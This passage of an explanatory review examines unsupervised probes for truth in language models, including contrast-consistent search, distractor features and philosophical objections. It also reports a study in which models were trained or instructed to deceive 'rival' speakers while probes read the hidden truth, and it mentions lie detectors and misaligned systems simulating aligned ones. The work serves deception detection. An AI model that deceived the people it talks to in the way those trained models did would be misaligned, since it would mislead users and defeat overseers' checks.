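Random labels contain no information about which answers are right. They can show the model what the questions look like and which words to answer with, and the model already has some idea of what "true" means in such a prompt. On these datasets, then, correct labels mostly helped the model recognise a task it could already do. In the blog posts, correct examples raised accuracy only slightly. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% without examples and about 78% with many correct ones. Their figure without examples was ten points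 higher than Wen and colleagues had reported, and they suspect that differences in the prompt format explain part of the discrepancy.

Their best simple method combined bootstrapping with the logical rules. In bootstrapping, the model first answers some questions without examples, and each round's answers then serve as worked examples for the next. Between rounds, the logical rules correct answers that contradict one another. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting. Training the model on its own labels instead recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. ICM's search for mutually predictable labels therefore seems to add little, although bootstrapping may increase predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones.

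In an appendix, Shrivastava and colleagues describe a probe that applies mutual predictability to activations. It did about as well as CCS, which they find unsurprising in hindsight because both methods look for a direction that separates two groups by a wide margin. On activations, mutual predictability amounts to much the same preference as the requirement in CCS, although the two sound very different.

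These good results depend on convenient data. The datasets were roughly balanced, and bootstrapping chose its examples so that half had the label "True". When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained about ten points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. The researchers see no strong reason to expect such techniques to recover superhuman knowledge, because a widespread human mistake can be both consistent and prominent.

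The experiment that mixed mathematics and political claims had a similar result. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in a post that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels satisfy the requirement very well because they follow one concept and are easy to predict from one another, even though the political questions have no correct answer.

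### Ensembles and easy questions

Canavan and colleagues combined many directions instead of strengthening the requirement. If the most prominent direction isn't truth, one of the others may be. They used 128 or 256 directions, either random or the leading components from PCA on pair differences, and tried two ways of weighting them.

The first uses agreement, adding one probe at a time and reversing any that disagrees with the ensemble so far on at least half of the training examples. This prevents the probes from cancelling each other out, but it favours whatever most of them detect. In the earlier example, a random direction followed the distractor more than truth about four times out of five, so an ensemble of such directions would probably follow the distractor too.

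The second rule gives more weight to probes that do well on easy labelled questions. A probe's weight is proportional to

exp[(AUROC on the easy questions − 0.5) / 0.1].

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. If it were the only good probe among 128, it would still have only 30% of the total weight, and the result would depend on how much the other 127 cancelled each other out. Directions with large variance also count for more, because their scores are larger. Canavan and colleagues tried scaling all the scores to the same variance, but this made the ensembles worse on the problems with the professor.

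On the political statements, every method except the ensembles of PCA directions followed political leaning when the question was about correctness. On the news comments, the ensembles followed toxicity, as did most of the other methods. The researchers could not tell from the unlabelled data which outcome to expect.

Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe on two losses at once, the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on easy comparisons of numbers. They hoped the hard questions would supply the relevant concepts and the easy labels would exclude the irrelevant ones. The combination was sometimes better than each loss alone, but it wasn't reliable either.

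The easy labels can exclude a distractor only if it appears in the easy questions. Suppose a model has one direction for truth and another, three times as large in scale, for agreement with a professor, and a probe gives both a weight of 1. The easy questions are number comparisons that don't mention a professor, so the probe gets all of them right. On the hard questions, truth contributes ±1 to the score and the professor's opinion contributes ±3, so the probe's answer always matches the professor's. Its CCS loss there is only about 0.007. Increasing all the weights would bring both this loss and the loss on the easy labels arbitrarily close to zero, so neither rules out the probe. Whether training finds such a probe depends on the starting point and the balance between the two losses.

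Easy labels also bring back the problem unsupervised methods were supposed to avoid, because someone has to know the answers to the easy questions and assume that the same direction represents truth on the hard ones. These labels can rule out a direction for punctuation or sentiment, but not one for what an intelligent person would believe. For example, ARC's direct translator and human simulator would both get every number comparison right, so labels for those comparisons can't distinguish them.

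### A character with coherent beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any constraint based on coherence. A powerful language model should be able to simulate what other people and systems believe, since this helps it predict what they write. If a simulated character's beliefs are coherent, they also satisfy any constraint based on coherence alone.

The table applies three requirements to the facts and to the beliefs of a character who knows a lot about animals but thinks that whales are fish.

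| Requirement | The facts | The character's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| "Whales are fish" and "Whales are not fish" get opposite values | false, true | true, false |
| "Whales are fish" and "A whale is a kind of fish" get the same value | false, false | true, true |
| "Whales are fish and cats are mammals" is true exactly when both parts are | false | true |

Both columns satisfy all three constraints. A wider set of statements might reveal a contradiction in the character's beliefs, since the character may also believe that whales feed their young on milk and that no fish does. More demanding constraints could therefore exclude characters who contradict themselves, but not one who has revised the belief about fish and milk to be consistent with the rest.

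In their post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues add that the character need not be human or less capable than the model. A misaligned superintelligent system, one whose goals conflict with ours, would probably have a very good model of an aligned one. A system might also represent a copy of itself that is wrong about the point in question but agrees with it on almost everything else, since it is useful to consider what would follow if one were wrong.

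A strict constraint could reject the right direction. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model's own beliefs closely obey the laws of probability, because keeping a large set of beliefs coherent requires extremely demanding calculations. A simple simulated character with few beliefs might satisfy the constraints better than the model does.

The experiments support this argument less firmly than they support the claim about prominent features. Probes followed Alice's opinion of film reviews, but the researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether two words matched. They also looked for clearer cases, using statements that suggested a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped CCS would find the beliefs of people with that stance, but the probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. They list possible causes, including a bug, a model too weak to detect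 the pattern, and a false hypothesis. Most of them still thought the hypothesis was 90% to 95% likely to be correct, and one thought it was 75% likely.

### Three candidates or three hundred?

Burns (2022) had considered this problem a year earlier in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. He accepts that a future model trained on human text will probably represent both what is true and what a human would say, and that CCS might find either. But he expects a model to represent only a few such "truth-like" features consistently. For an arbitrary question, it may be useful to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it, but rarely whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt mentions him.

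If there are only a few candidates, a researcher could list them by finding one direction with low loss, then another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Burns suspects that further unsupervised constraints could then pick out the model's own beliefs, but says the CCS paper does not show that anyone can separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say.

Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, attributes three candidates to Burns: a human, an aligned superhuman system and a misaligned one. Because language models are good at role-play, Huben thinks there could be hundreds, one for each political or religious outlook a model can imitate. These would agree on some questions and disagree on others, and the majority could be wrong. He allows that the model's own knowledge may produce a stronger signal than the rest, but wants to see this tested.

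Farquhar and colleagues later answered Burns in a similar way. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. A model also has room for these beliefs because of superposition, which means storing many more features than its activations have dimensions, in directions that overlap only slightly.

The two sides disagree less than it seems from these numbers, because Burns counts only the features that a model represents consistently. Farquhar and colleagues think it likely that some features appear only after a particular prompt. A model might be able to imitate hundreds of outlooks but represent only two or three of them for a given question. The features it represents would then depend on the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that the model's own knowledge may not be among them for some prompts.

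The length of the list matters less than it seems to, because picking one of three candidates takes at most two yes-or-no decisions, and picking one of 300 takes at most nine. Finding questions that could settle those decisions is harder. The candidates have to disagree on them, and somebody has to know what the model itself believes. Knowing the right answers isn't enough, because they would only identify the most accurate candidate, which could be a simulated expert who knows better than the model. On questions that nobody can answer, even the candidates' accuracy can't be checked.

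Errors make the list itself difficult to draw up. CCS was right about 71% of the time in 2022. If two probes for the same feature each had this accuracy and made independent errors, they would agree on only about 59% of the questions. A researcher who found two probes that agreed this rarely couldn't easily tell whether they measured one belief poorly or two different beliefs fairly well.

### Evidence that would decide it

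Farquhar and colleagues name three results that would make them much more optimistic about unsupervised methods based on consistency:

- a demonstration, from the model's internal workings, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge;
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to identify the model's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that a method has found.

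Without such results, five members of the team estimated a greater than 95% chance that CCS won't directly help with alignment strategies, and a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general won't.

The first result would provide a property specific to the model's own beliefs, which coherence can't do. Tests by von Klinski and colleagues hint that the model's own beliefs can be distinguished from others. A character's private false belief didn't mislead their PCA probe on Llama 3.3 70B, though the probe had more guidance than CCS has and performed worse when the model had to play such a character.

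Models that make deliberate mistakes come closest to the third result. Mallen and colleagues know both the right answers and the wrong ones their models learned to give when the prompt names Bob, so they can tell which a probe follows. But the models give right answers when the prompt names Alice, who is also a character. A probe that recovers the right answers from Bob's prompts has found something more accurate than Bob's beliefs. It is still unclear whether that is the model's own view or what Alice would say, because the two agree on every question in the test.

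A more direct test of Burns's hypothesis would count the coherent directions under many prompts, some with no characters and some with several. If Burns is right, prompts without characters should produce only a few such directions, and one of them should persist as characters are added or removed. If Huben is right, there should be many directions even without characters, or no single direction should persist. Researchers would still have to show that a persistent direction represents the model's own views, since one representing the views of an average well-informed person might persist just as well.

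Experiments on current models may not be able to settle the question. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues argued that a model trained only to predict human text has no beliefs of its own, just an average of human opinion that it adjusts to the context. Burns similarly guesses that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing beyond it. If so, the methods could look successful on those models without having been tested on cases where the model's beliefs differ from ours.

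## Is the constraint the hypothesis in another form?

CCS assumes that a model's values for truth are opposite across each contrast pair, searches for a direction with that property, and presents the result as a truth direction. This reasoning can look circular, but someone who objects to it could mean three different things:

- The definition is circular. "Truth direction" just means a direction that meets the constraint, so the claim to have found one is empty.
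- The evidence counts twice. The constraint selects the direction and then serves as evidence that it is the right one.
- The constraint is insufficient. Truth has to meet it, but other features meet it too.

The objection that the constraint defines truth circularly contradicts the objection that it is insufficient to identify truth. If "truth direction" meant only a direction that meets the constraint, a probe that met it by sorting film reviews according to the words "Banana" and "Shed" would have found truth. Anyone who says the probe found the wrong feature is using a standard of truth other than the loss.

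### Can a direction meet the constraint and still be wrong?

Burns and colleagues set out to answer questions with well-defined answers and measure success against answer keys, so they don't define truth by the loss. After reporting their accuracies, they ask in what sense CCS finds "truth" at all, since in practice it only finds a direction that classifies well. By their standard, a probe with a low loss and wrong answers has failed. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes for factual sentences failed in this way, with losses close to zero but accuracy little better than chance. A circular definition of truth as low loss would count those probes as almost perfect truth directions.

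The charge of circular definition fits a weaker hypothesis much better, namely that some feature takes opposite values on the two texts of each pair. Schouten and Bloem remark that one would expect any binary feature, not just truth, to have the consistency property, so a low loss supports this weaker hypothesis. The hypothesis is close to a restatement of the constraint. It could still be false, because a model might encode no such feature along a single direction, and the loss on new pairs would then be high. But it would be surprising if no feature differed, since someone wrote the two texts to be opposites.

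A user can also make the definition circular in practice. Suppose a user has no known answers, runs CCS ten times and accepts the direction with the lowest loss as the truth direction. No answer from that probe could then be evidence that the direction is wrong.

The constraint is indeed insufficient to identify truth, as the theorems and the distractor experiments show. But the claim that truth must meet the constraint needs qualifying, because a model's own beliefs may be slightly incoherent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore require only approximate coherence.

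### Counting the same evidence twice

Mayo (2014) describes double counting as a rule of inference in which a researcher uses data to construct or select a hypothesis that fits them, then uses the same data as evidence for it. In CCS, the data are the activations of the training pairs, and the hypothesis is that a specific direction represents truth. Training selects the direction because its loss on those pairs is low, so the low loss is no further evidence that the direction represents truth.

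In one version of this objection, what matters is whether scientists used a fact to build the theory, not when they learned it. *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) discusses Mercury's orbit as an example. Astronomers already knew the details of the orbit when Einstein proposed general relativity, but he hadn't used them to construct the theory, so they could still support it. A creationist who writes the known fossils into the account of creation also fits known facts, but Worrall objects that the creationist needed the fossils to construct the account.

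By this standard, the accuracies reported in 2022 are legitimate evidence even though the answer keys existed before CCS, because training didn't use the keys and they affected the result only through the choice of sign. The loss on new pairs is also legitimate evidence, unlike the loss on the training pairs, because training never used the new pairs and a direction that had merely fitted noise would do badly on them.

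Some philosophers reject the ban on double counting. Hudson (2006) reports Colin Howson's view that evidence can support a hypothesis built to fit it. Someone who counts 37 people in a room gets the hypothesis "there are 37 people here" from the count, but the count is still excellent evidence for it because the count would have been different if there had been 40 people. A low training loss is weaker evidence because training could have reached it by finding truth, a distractor or, given enough dimensions, no meaningful feature at all.

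Testing on new pairs removes the double counting. It should also satisfy predictivists, who hold that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicts it than when someone fits the theory to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*). But a "Banana" probe predicts a low loss on new pairs just as well as a truth probe does. Worrall gives a similar example from astronomy, the precession of the equinoxes, which comes from a slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Newton's and Einstein's theories both account for it naturally, so it supports both without favoring either.

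### What a low loss is worth

Worrall mostly discusses theories that logically entail the evidence. A truth direction only makes a low loss likely, so the comparison needs probabilities. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a researcher has found a direction and thinks it equally likely to follow truth or a distractor. On new pairs, the chance of a low loss is 0.95 if it follows truth and 0.90 if it follows the distractor. When the loss turns out to be low, Bayes' rule gives

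P(truth | low loss) = (0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The researcher then runs an independent test that a truth direction passes with probability 0.8 and the distractor passes with probability 0.2.

| Evidence so far | Chance of the new result under truth | Chance under the distractor | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 |
| Low loss on new pairs | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
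| Independent test passed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.81 |

The independent test accounts for nearly all of the increase in probability, and would have raised it to 0.80 by itself. The researcher would need about 26 further low losses, each independent of the others, to have the same effect. Running CCS 26 times on the same pairs wouldn't provide them, because a distractor that gives a low loss once will probably do so again.

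A high loss would have been more informative. It has a probability of 0.05 under truth and 0.10 under the distractor, so it would lower the probability of truth from 0.50 to 0.33. A requirement that truth nearly always meets is more useful for rejecting candidates than for choosing among those that pass.

The example leaves out the possibility that the direction doesn't reliably follow anything. Suppose this is as likely beforehand as the direction following truth or following a distractor, and that such a direction gives a low loss on new pairs only 10% of the time.

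| The direction follows | Before | Chance of a low loss | After a low loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| A distractor | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Nothing reliable | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The low loss raises the probability that the direction follows some feature that flips across pairs from 0.67 to 0.95, so it is good evidence for this weaker hypothesis. Truth also becomes more probable, but only because the third possibility is now very unlikely, and truth is still only slightly more probable than the distractor.

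Burns and colleagues claim that few other features are likely to be consistent in this way, which is in effect a claim about the starting probabilities. Truth has a starting probability of 0.50 if there is one equally plausible distractor, but only 0.10 if there are nine, and the same low loss and independent test then raise it only to 0.32. The loss of a single probe can't show how many distractors there are, so the claim needs separate evidence.

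The hard part is finding a test with odds of 0.8 to 0.2. If the rival is Alice's opinion, the researcher could use questions she gets wrong. But someone must know the right answers to those questions and must have thought of Alice's opinion as a rival.

### Newman's objection to pure structure

A dispute from the 1920s offers an analogy for the theorems about the CCS loss. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. For example, when we hear notes of different pitch, we can infer that their causes can be ordered by some property, but not which property.

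Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that such knowledge would be almost empty. Suppose four people sit in a circle and each knows only their two neighbours. We can give any four coins the same structure by listing the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 and calling two coins "related" if they appear as a pair on the list. So if we know only that some relation among the coins has this structure, we know only that there are enough coins.

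The first theorem about CCS is similar. For any way of answering the questions, some probe gives those answers with zero loss, so we can't tell which answers are right from the existence of such a probe.

Newman considered two ways to rescue Russell, and both resemble defences of CCS. One is to allow only "real" relations and exclude those made up by listing pairs. Newman answered that once the objects have names, one can construct unwanted relations that aren't just lists, such as the relation between two objects whose names come from different alphabets. Requiring the CCS probe to be linear is a similar restriction, but it doesn't exclude a distractor that the model really encodes.

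The other fix is to count only "important" relations. Newman objected that if we know nothing about the relations except which objects they connect, we can't compare their importance. This is less of a problem for CCS, because researchers can measure how much the activations vary along each direction. But a direction's variance doesn't show whether it represents truth.

Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, which fixes what the structure is about. Known answers could play that role for a probe.

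The analogy has limits, and philosophers still argue about Newman's objection. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only how many objects there are. On the second, we know how the relations between objects are structured but not which objects they are, which is far from trivial. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman never showed structural knowledge to be uninformative. The objection also applies less to CCS than to Russell, because CCS uses activations from a real model and its user knows what the sentences mean. From a low loss on new pairs, the user learns something about how the model arranges its activations, but not which feature is responsible.

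### Four standards for a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that coherence alone can't identify beliefs, because too many other properties of sentences are coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein repeat the argument with three examples of such properties: being true at a particular possible world, being something most Westerners believe, and being both true and easy to verify.

Possible worlds are the strongest example. In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could have been, such as one in which Paris had become a Spanish city. The laws of logic hold in every possible world. For example, a statement and its negation always have opposite truth values, and a conjunction is true exactly when both of its parts are. Adding more of these laws to the loss could therefore never single out the actual world.

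The other two examples satisfy the consistency requirement only on some questions. On an obscure question, most Westerners may believe neither the statement nor its negation, so both get the value "no", which violates the requirement. When the truth is hard to verify, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and easy to verify, so both again get "no". But benchmarks mostly contain settled questions that are easy to check, and on those both properties can follow truth closely.

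Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting a representation as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Does the CCS loss test it? | Did the 2022 experiments test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right values on questions the model should be able to answer | No | Yes, with answer keys |
| Coherence | Values that respect logic and survive rewording | Only for the two texts of a pair | Partly, through several prompt wordings |
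| Uniformity | The same way of reading truth in every subject | No, unless the training data cover several subjects | Partly, through several datasets |
| Use | A model that relies on the representation when it produces its output | No | No |

They include accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models perform so well, and false beliefs would seldom do that. They compare this standard to the principle of charity, the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that interpreting a stranger's language requires assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true. The assumption covers simple matters such as whether it is raining, so a model could still be wrong about monetary policy.

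Coherence is the only standard that a researcher can check without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd, so a probe should accept exactly one of "The number is even" and "The number is odd". Coherence also requires much more than opposite values for a statement and its negation. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a method that works for two statements should also work for their conjunction.

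There is fairly good evidence that CCS satisfies uniformity. In addition to the transfer results, a single probe that Burns and colleagues trained on all ten datasets averaged 71.5%, about the same as separate probes. But Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses between subjects as two ways of reading truth, and the 2022 tests would have hidden such a reversal because Burns and colleagues chose the sign separately for each test set.

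### Labels can have the same ambiguity

Researchers could use labels to measure a probe's accuracy, which the CCS loss doesn't test. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that the questions with reliable labels are exactly those on which truth coincides with other properties. A test set has to leave out "humans have free will", which has no settled answer, and use statements like "Paris is in France", which is true but also easy to look up and in line with scientific and popular opinion. Accuracy on such a set therefore doesn't show which of these properties the probe tracks.

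*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a preprint from September, studies a simple case, a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from question to question so that neither letter always stands for 1.

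With allies, the true bit is also the answer that the game prescribes, so a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would be trained on exactly the same labels. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the labels differ because the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth.

On rival questions, the same scores therefore have one AUROC for truth and another for the prescribed answer, and the two must add up to one. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards for deceiving rivals. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally questions had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes that Jayabahu trained on ally and rival questions together ranked the true bit perfectly, so the low AUROC for truth does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

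| Model | Rival questions answered falsely | Truth AUROC, trained on allies | Truth AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
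| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the models gave rivals the same value regardless of the bit, and the probes trained on allies mostly followed truth. When two features are perfectly aliased, something other than the labels determines which one a probe follows. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on ally questions under the same prompt. On rival questions, one had a truth AUROC of 0.080, and the other, which had learned its direction under a different prompt, had 0.986.

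The perfect scores in the last column need some caution. Training on both kinds of question used about twice as many examples and also needed labels for rivals, and Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy the model has kept. In a harder version, the model has to infer the bit from the sizes of two queues and a rule for comparing them. On Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of question could read the stated bit by layer 4, but for the inferred bit it stayed at chance up to layer 16 before rising to 1.000. The delay suggests that the model computes the inferred bit instead of copying it. But no model learned to deceive rivals reliably in this version.

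The ambiguity is like the one in CCS, except that labels can resolve it. Once the training data include labelled cases in which truth and the prescribed answer differ, a probe for the prescribed answer no longer fits the labels. Adding unlabelled cases of this kind does not resolve the ambiguity in CCS, as the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" showed.

However, a labelled probe needs suitable examples, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving anyone may have no labelled examples of deception. Von Klinski and colleagues recommend training data in which truth varies independently of confounding concepts, but the researcher must still guess which concepts those are.

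### Does changing the direction change the answer?

Neither the CCS loss nor an accuracy score tests whether a model uses the direction. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change an activation along the direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

It is simple to test whether a model uses a representation of grammatical number. After "People", a model predicts "are". If a researcher edits the activation to represent a singular noun, the model should switch to "is". Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar test by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true and moved the activations from the "true" side to the "false" side. If this systematically makes the model's verdicts less accurate, that is evidence that the model was using the representation.

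But changing a direction that represents the upcoming answer "True", or what a character in the prompt believes, could also change the model's verdict. A successful intervention therefore shows that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't always show that the direction represents truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a better kind of test with an imagined example. A model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to stay dry in the rain. If a researcher changes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should choose the newspaper. The model has to use the statement to solve a problem, not judge whether it is true. Changing a truth direction should therefore affect the choice, but there is no obvious reason why changing a direction for the answer "True" would. Such tests are hard to design for models in general, because the effect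 of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, and a true belief helps both a model that informs its users and one that deceives them.

There is a geometrical problem as well. The direction that best reads truth can differ from the one that changes it, as Schouten and Bloem point out. Suppose that an activation has two numbers:

(truth + k, k)

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is truth (+1 or −1) plus k, the value of another feature, and the second is k alone. A probe can read truth perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). To change truth from +1 to −1 without affecting k, a researcher must subtract 2 from the first number and leave the second alone. If the researcher instead moves the activation along the probe's direction, subtracting 1 from the first number and adding 1 to the second, truth still changes from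 +1 to −1, but k also rises by 1. Either feature could then cause a change in the model's answer, and if the answer stays the same, the two effects may have cancelled out.

Jayabahu found that a direction can read the truth well and still have little effect on a model's answers. On the Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, pushing activations along the direction that read the true bit perfectly produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the push was longer than a typical activation. Jayabahu repeated the test at layer 32 of the same base model, this time instructed to deceive rather than trained to. For questions where the bit was 1, pushes along the direction trained on both allies and rivals moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while pushes along the direction trained only on allies moved it between 16% and 93%. The direction trained on both read the truth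 better but affected behaviour less, so a researcher who chose between the two by causal effect would have picked the worse truth probe.

Even the larger effect has another possible explanation. Jayabahu added the same push on every question, which could make the model more likely to answer 1 whatever the true bit is. A sharper test would be to predict how each answer should change, then push towards "true" on some questions and "false" on others.

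Unlike CCS, intervention can therefore provide evidence that the model uses a direction, but it doesn't replace the other standards. In the Bayesian example, an intervention would count as the strong independent test only if a truth direction were much more likely than the alternatives to produce the observed changes. The umbrella test might meet that condition, but changing the model's answer to "Is this statement true?" often won't.

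### When is an assumption good enough?

A defender of CCS can reply that every measurement relies on assumptions. Using a mercury thermometer requires assuming that mercury expands steadily as it gets warmer, but nobody concludes that temperature is just the length of a column of mercury. Using labelled probes requires assuming that the labels are right and that they match what the model represents as true. Schouten and Bloem consider it an advantage of CCS that it doesn't require the second assumption.

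This defence works when someone can check the assumption by other means. For example, a researcher can check a mercury thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, and against a gas thermometer. CCS assumes that truth is the feature its training will find in the pairs. A researcher can test this assumption by measuring the probe's accuracy on questions with known answers, including some where suspected distractors disagree with the truth. If the probe does well, it is reasonable to use it for similar questions, even though its training assumed something about truth. A user who only wants to sort film reviews doesn't need to know whether the direction represents a belief.

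The defence is weaker on questions that nobody can answer. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so checks in ice and boiling water can't show that a mercury thermometer works at −60 °C. Testing that requires another instrument that works above and below mercury's freezing point. Similarly, accuracy on easy questions supports a probe's answers to hard ones only if there is reason to expect the same direction to represent truth on both, and the consistency requirement doesn't provide one.

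A second instrument also has to rest on different assumptions from the first. PCA on pair differences is a poor check on CCS because both methods favour opposite scores and large variance. Cooney ran into a related problem when testing lie detectors on models with hidden beliefs. To confirm that the models held those beliefs, Cooney checked the reasoning they wrote before answering. The only detector that remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, judged this same reasoning. Cooney attributes part of its success to the checking procedure, which favoured beliefs that show up in such reasoning.
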